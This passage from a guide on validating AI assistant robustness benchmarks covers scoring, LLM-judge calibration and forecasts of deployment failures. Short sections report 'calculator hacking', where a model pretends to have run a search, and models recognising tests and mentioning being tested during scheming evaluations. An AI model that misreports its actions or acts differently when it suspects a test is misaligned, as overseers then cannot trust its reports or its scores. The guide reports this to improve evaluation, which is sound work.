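| Agent | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 | People |
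|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 78% | 85% | 68% |
| B | 74% | 70% | 79% | 57% |
| C | 72% | 73% | 75% | 60% |

All three simulators rank A first, and so do people. Among people, A leads B by 11 points and C by 8, with margins of error of about 7 points. If no user group shows a clear reversal, the shop can rank A first. It should report B and C as tied, because their order differs between simulators and the 3-point difference among people is within the margin of error.

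With 100 conversations per agent in each user group, the margin of error on the difference between agents within one group is about 13 points. The shop could detect a large reversal, such as A doing much worse with older customers, but not a small one.

Simulated success rates can be inaccurate even when the ranking condition holds. The shop can use the human sample to correct the simulated rate for the whole benchmark. Suppose A succeeds on 77% of all tasks with simulated users. If it succeeds on 75% of the sampled tasks with simulated users and 63% with people, the shop subtracts the 12-point difference and estimates a rate of 65%. This works only if the sample represents the full set of tasks and the expected users, or if the shop weights it to do so. The shop should collect new human conversations when it changes the simulator or adds an agent that behaves very differently from the ones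 people have tested.

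## Scoring the benchmark and checking that it predicts real failures

A benchmark run produces thousands of passes and failures. Their average is useful for a quick comparison, but it hides most of what a robustness benchmark exists to find. The builder should therefore report four numbers:

- **Average success** is the share of all test conversations that pass.
- **Worst-group success** is the success rate for the user group or condition with which the assistant does worst.
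- **Worst-variant success** counts only the version of each item that gives the assistant the most trouble, then averages over items.
- **Success on every one of k tries** is how often the assistant passes the same item k times in a row.

Suppose a shop tests its assistant on a question about returns, asking it ten times in each of four wordings, and the assistant passes 10, 10, 9 and 2 times. The average pass rate is 78%, but the rate for the worst wording is 20%, so a customer who uses that wording will usually get a bad answer.

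The lowest of several scores is partly due to bad luck. If an assistant's true success rate is 80% for each of ten groups and the builder runs 100 conversations per group, the lowest observed rate will be about 74% on average. The builder should measure the worst group again with new conversations, as with the worst combinations in a search.

### Passing every time

Someone who relies on an assistant for the same job every day needs it to work every time. The average pass rate doesn't determine how consistent an assistant is, so the builder has to run each item several times. If tries are independent, an assistant with a 90% chance of passing each task has a 43% chance of passing a given task eight times in a row (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). An assistant that always passes half the tasks and passes each of the others 80% of the time has the same average, but its chance of passing a randomly chosen task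 eight times in a row is 58% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.58).

If an assistant passes c of n runs of an item, the usual estimate of its chance of passing k in a row is the share of all possible selections of k runs that contain only passes:

success on all k tries = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 5 passes in 6 runs and k = 4, 5 of the 15 possible sets of 4 runs contain only passes, which gives an estimate of 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power gives 48%, and estimates made that way are too high on average.

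*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applied this formula to simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four closely related questions, and 18 models answered each question six times. The paper used these answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 right answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on the 16-answer measure. Each of these five gave at least one right answer in every family.

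GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors fell at random, it would give 16 right answers in a row about 70% of the time. It actually scored 92.4%, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Averaged over all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model failed all six times and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. A builder should report the two kinds of failure separately, since asking again may fix an occasional failure but not a permanent one.

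Rare events can change such a score a lot. Safety filters blocked only 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's answers, but counting these as failures lowered its 16-answer score from 67.4% to 63.0%. A builder should decide in advance how to count blocked and cut-off answers, and publish the score with and without counting them as failures.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so the questions don't represent everyday use. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than the best models, because people tried only one question from each family, once and without tools. They were right 90.8% of the time, but that figure is inflated because the final set includes only families in which at least three of four people solved that question.

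### Why variants of one item are not independent

Each model answers the 544 questions six times, which gives 3,264 answers. If these were independent, a score of 97.8% would have a margin of error of 0.5 points. Kelly and colleagues report 1.5 points, the margin expected from about 370 independent answers. The margin is wider mostly because a model that fails a question once tends to fail it again.

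The margin comes from many random draws of 136 families from the original 136, with the score recomputed for each draw. A family can appear more than once in a draw or not at all. Because each draw includes or omits whole families, the margin reflects how much the score depends on which families the benchmark happens to contain.

Variants can be less alike than their wording suggests. For the top 12 models, results on questions in the same family had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20. Four variants are then worth about 2.5 to 3.1 unrelated items, by the formula used earlier for prompts from the same person. The correlation will vary between benchmarks, so a builder has to measure it. In a benchmark of conversations, the units to redraw are the original scenarios, or the people if each person contributed several.

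Failures that several models share are worth rechecking. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 of the family's 89 failed answers. The variant had passed a manual check, so it may be hard, but a wrong answer key would produce the same pattern.

### Uneven performance within a benchmark

Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose a number called HARMONY that indicates how well an average represents the different parts of a benchmark. Let part i contain a share wᵢ of the items, let aᵢ be the model's accuracy on it, and let μ be the overall accuracy. With k parts:

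Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY = −(1 / ln k) Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A part counts for less if the model's accuracy on it is far from the average. The value b sets what counts as far, based on the typical spread of the accuracies, and is never less than 2 points. The result is 1 if all parts count equally and approaches 0 if one part dominates.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues calculated HARMONY for 36 models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, then removed very similar items to make the benchmarks more balanced. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, the set of yes-no questions, but often shifted significantly on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions. However, they removed a larger share of items, up to half, from benchmarks with low HARMONY, which could explain part of the larger shifts.

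HARMONY can't replace the scores for each part. Because b grows with the spread, four parts of equal size with accuracies of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% have a HARMONY of 0.93, and so do four with 78%, 76%, 74% and 72%, even though the lowest score is 60% in the first case and 72% in the second. HARMONY can also be low when performance is even. If one part contains 70% of the items and three others contain 10% each, equal accuracy on all four gives a HARMONY of only 0.68.

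Uzunoğlu and colleagues mostly use a model's predictions to divide a benchmark into parts, but the formula also works with fixed parts. In a benchmark of conversations, factors such as dialect or missing information already provide suitable parts. A table of success rates by factor shows where the problem is, and HARMONY can help flag the benchmarks where such a table is most needed to interpret the average.

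### Checking model judges against people

A program can check whether a booking went through, but judging whether a warning was clear usually requires reading it. Most benchmark builders use a language model for this, and its errors change the scores.

*Sensitivity* is the share of good conversations that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad ones that it fails. Together they determine the pass rate that the judge reports:

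reported rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from items that people have also scored, and includes the uncertainty of those estimates in the margin of error.

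The correction can widen a false gap between two assistants if the judge's error rates differ between them. Suppose assistants A and B both succeed 70% of the time, and the judge passes 95% of the good conversations from each. It also passes 10% of A's bad conversations and 30% of B's, because B's mistakes sound more convincing. The judge's pass rates are then 69.5% for A and 75.5% for B. If the builder pools the human labels and assumes that the judge passes 20% of bad conversations from both, the corrected rates are 66% and 74%, so the false gap grows from 6 points to 8. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that builders justify any calibration shared between models and report how much the judge's quality differs between them.

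In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many communities, two judges were most lenient with the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. Judges can also err in opposite directions. In *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian benchmark, 64% of one judge's errors about whether an answer was correct were too strict, while 77% of another's were too generous.

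Adding judges helps less than one might expect because judges often make the same errors. The two judges in *CulturalRiddles* shared about two-thirds of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) took 84 confident errors by one judge and checked the verdicts of three language models on the same cases. The models repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. Some of these may not be errors, because human raters had disagreed about most of the cases that had several ratings.

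Human labels therefore need checking too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which 28 people graded computing work using the same scoring guide, with almost no agreement. The τ-bench participants also showed that a customer's verdict can differ from the official one. Each conversation in the calibration set needs at least two independent labels from people who know the subject.

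Judges can also be less accurate for some user groups than for others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that judges usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time on whether a model had complied with a request or refused it, but that agreement was notably lower for Igbo. If a judge wrongly fails good answers in one language, the assistant will look less robust in that language than it is.

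Matters of taste may have no single right label. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) points out that a judge can match the average of all raters and still disagree with every group. For example, older customers might accept 40% of an assistant's blunt replies and younger customers 80%. If the two groups are the same size, a judge that accepts 60% matches the overall average but neither group. The builder should record each rater's group and compare the judge with each group separately.

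### Finding the faulty turn

A judge can fail a conversation for the wrong reason, which makes its verdict useless for diagnosis. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with pairs of conversations about the same document. One conversation in each pair has a single planted flaw. The judge must name the worse conversation, the turn with the flaw and the type of flaw, and gets credit only if all three are right.

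They tested 21 judges and rated the judges and pairs on one scale. A judge rated 400 points above a pair has 10-to-1 odds of judging it correctly. The judges' ratings ranged from 762 to 1,959, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top. Weak judges labelled far too many flaws as evasion. Rewriting the instructions did not bring Claude Opus 4.7, a mid-ranked judge, up to the level of two related models, so replacing a weak judge may work better than rewording its prompt.

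The hardest type of flaw to identify was answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, while invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest. Many multi-factor failures begin when an assistant guesses a missing fact, as the pharmacy's assistant did with the child's weight. A judge that reliably catches invented facts may still miss such a guess.

GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the test conversations and ranked second as a judge. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set instead, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. The model that writes the test or simulates the user should therefore not also be a judge.

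The planted labels are sometimes wrong. Tang and colleagues checked 120 of the 703 pairs by hand and found 17 that were wrong or ambiguous (14%). They removed those 17 and the hardest 5% of pairs, where such problems were most common. If the sample was representative, at least about 50 faulty pairs probably remain among the 652 in the final set.

A builder can use the same method on a smaller scale by taking conversations that human reviewers have passed, planting one fault in a known turn of each, and asking the judge to find it. The test should also include real failures, because planted faults may be easier to spot. The judge should do the same task in this check as in the benchmark. When Tang and colleagues had judges rate single conversations from 1 to 10 instead of comparing two, the ranking of the judges changed noticeably (a rank correlation of 0.81 between the two orderings).

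### A test of predictive validity

Accurate scoring doesn't show that a benchmark forecasts failures in use. To test that, the builder has to make predictions that later data can contradict:

1. **Fix the benchmark.** Freeze the items, the simulated users, the verifier and the weights.
2. **Write down the predictions.** For each assistant, predict the failure rate under each condition and for each combination of interest. Also record what a simple guess would predict, such as no change from the previous period.
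3. **Hold back later usage.** Choose a period after the release, and let nobody on the team look at its outcomes before filing the predictions.
4. **Label a sample.** Draw conversations at random under each condition and apply the same pass criteria, with people checking the verifier again.
5. **Compare.** Check the size of the errors, the direction of any change, and whether the predictions beat the simple guess.

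A company can compare assistants by randomly assigning users to them during the same weeks. Otherwise, a change in who uses the service could look like a difference between assistants.

Suppose the pharmacy replaces its assistant. The table shows the percentage of conversations that fail.

| Condition | Benchmark forecast | Old assistant's rate | New assistant's rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent English, weight given | 4% | 5% | 5% |
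| Broken English only | 5% | 9% | 6% |
| Weight missing only | 6% | 12% | 5% |
| Both | 40% | 30% | 32% |

The forecasts are off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, and the old rates by about 1.4. The benchmark also predicts an interaction of 33 points (40 − 5 − 6 + 4), compared with 26 in use. The pharmacy would have good reason to trust the benchmark's warning about the combination, though not the exact 40%.

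Small samples could easily produce a misleading table. With 400 conversations per condition, a 5% failure rate has a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. If only 4.5% of customers have both problems, finding 400 such conversations means sorting through nearly 9,000. Confirming a smaller interaction would take the much larger samples described earlier.

### How well OpenAI's forecasts held

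OpenAI has run the most thorough test of this kind, by replaying real conversations as described earlier. It announced the idea in December 2025 and published the full results in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The same grader judged the replies from the replay and, after release, the real ones. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI made forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour.

OpenAI filed its first forecasts before the release in March 2026. It revised them after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. It later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison.

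For comparison, OpenAI used its existing tests, made of difficult prompts that had caused bad behaviour in the past. Over three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replayed conversations predicted the direction of change in 12 of these and the difficult prompts in 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had passed every test, so the scores couldn't show a change. Even if a benchmark made of known failures is good for finding problems, it can be poor at forecasting how common they will be, though 13 cases is a small sample.

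The forecasts did not beat the simplest guess overall. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor, GPT-5.2, gave a slightly better average score, and the difference was well within chance (p = 0.66). OpenAI scored each forecast p with a formula that penalizes it for making the outcome surprising, where K is the number of bad replies among N:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

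Common behaviours weigh heavily in this score. Excluding just the fabricated facts category would have given the forecasts the better total. The forecasts also had smaller errors in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a company most needs a forecast.

The worst prediction error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The error came mostly from a mismatch between the test software and the real service, not from a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the service, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Benchmark builders should therefore test the complete product, including its tools and system instructions.

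In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the forecasts with old WildChat conversations. For 95% of the forecasts, the real rate was within a factor of about 11 of the forecast rate. Within each kind of failure, the predicted ranking of five models had an average correlation of 0.57 with their ranking in real use. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds most closely tied to tools and longer tasks than for the others, so an outside tester can't use such data to certify an agent.

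These studies are encouraging evidence for replay but weaker evidence for multi-factor benchmarks. OpenAI forecast rates for kinds of behaviour, not for factors or their combinations, and each replay produced only one new reply. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Replay could still miss a failure that builds up over five turns, because an older model wrote all the earlier replies.

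### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it does with users. OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use. It labelled 99% to 100% of ordinary benchmark runs as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replays of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py".

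A model can recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning in 27% of runs. It never did so in the public coding and mathematics benchmarks, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests when asked.

A builder can run the same check by mixing benchmark conversations with real ones and asking several models to sort them. If the models succeed, the next step is to find the clue they used, perhaps that simulated users write in complete, polite sentences. The builder can then run each item with and without the clue. This is better than comparing pass rates on recognised and unrecognised items, because the two groups may differ in difficulty. If removing the clue lowers the pass rate while the task stays the same, the original score was too high.

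### Leaks, and when to replace items

Once a benchmark is public, its items can end up in training data. Kelly and colleagues published 28 of their 136 families and kept the rest private. They kept each family whole because publishing one variant would reveal much of the others in its family. They also chose the public families so that model rankings on them almost exactly matched those on the full set (a correlation of 0.97). If a later model scores 10 points higher on the public families than on the private ones, and earlier models scored about the same on both, the public items have probably leaked into the later model's training data.

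Private items also become outdated, because users and products change. OpenAI's forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average with the old WildChat conversations, more than with recent conversations. WildChat's unusual users probably explain part of the gap.

Replacing items makes scores from different years hard to compare. A builder can keep a private core unchanged, replace the rest on a schedule, and run the same few models on both versions. Suppose a model scores 80% on the old version and 74% on the new one. Its odds of passing fell from 4 to about 2.8, so the new version is harder by a factor of about 1.4. A new model that scores 80% on the new version should then score about 85% on the old one. This estimate should use several models, because any one of them may happen to be weak on the new items.

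Those models must stay available. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help select questions, but Google had withdrawn it by the time of the evaluation and was sending its traffic to a newer model. Models with downloadable weights are safer.

The builder should immediately remove leaked items and items with a wrong answer key. It is harder to decide whether to drop items that every model passes. Tang and colleagues drop pairs on which all judges get the same result, because these can't affect the ranking. In a robustness benchmark, though, dropping items that every model passes would make assistants look steadily worse at tasks they have mastered. The builder can instead run a sample of these items less often and still count them in the overall rate. Running the sample also catches updates that break something that used to work.

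### A release checklist

Before releasing a benchmark, the builder should write down which results would count against it, set a threshold for each, and name someone to check for those results after release. Some problems only require removing items. But if the forecasts fail, the builder has to withdraw the claim that the scores predict performance in use, although the benchmark may still be good for finding faults.

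No list of failures is complete, so the last check is to look for unlisted ones. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find them from how users respond. Many users don't react to a failure, so the builder should also read a random sample of conversations.

| Check | Evidence that the benchmark has failed |
|---|---|
| Correct responses | Qualified people disagree about what the assistant should do, or do much worse themselves on the shifted set |
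| Margins of error | The ranking changes when the builder redraws whole scenarios or repeats the runs |
| Verifier | Its error rates differ between assistants or user groups by enough to reverse a conclusion |
| Simulated users | People who try the same tasks clearly rank the assistants in a different order |
| Recognition | Removing a clue that reveals the test lowers the pass rate |
| Leaks | New models gain much more on public items than on private ones |
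| Failure rates | The forecasts are no better than assuming last period's rates, even where rates changed |
| Factors | The conditions with the highest predicted failure rates cause no extra failures in use |
| Combinations | A large predicted interaction is absent from a sample big enough to detect it |
| Coverage | Later conversations contain a common or serious type of failure that no item tests |
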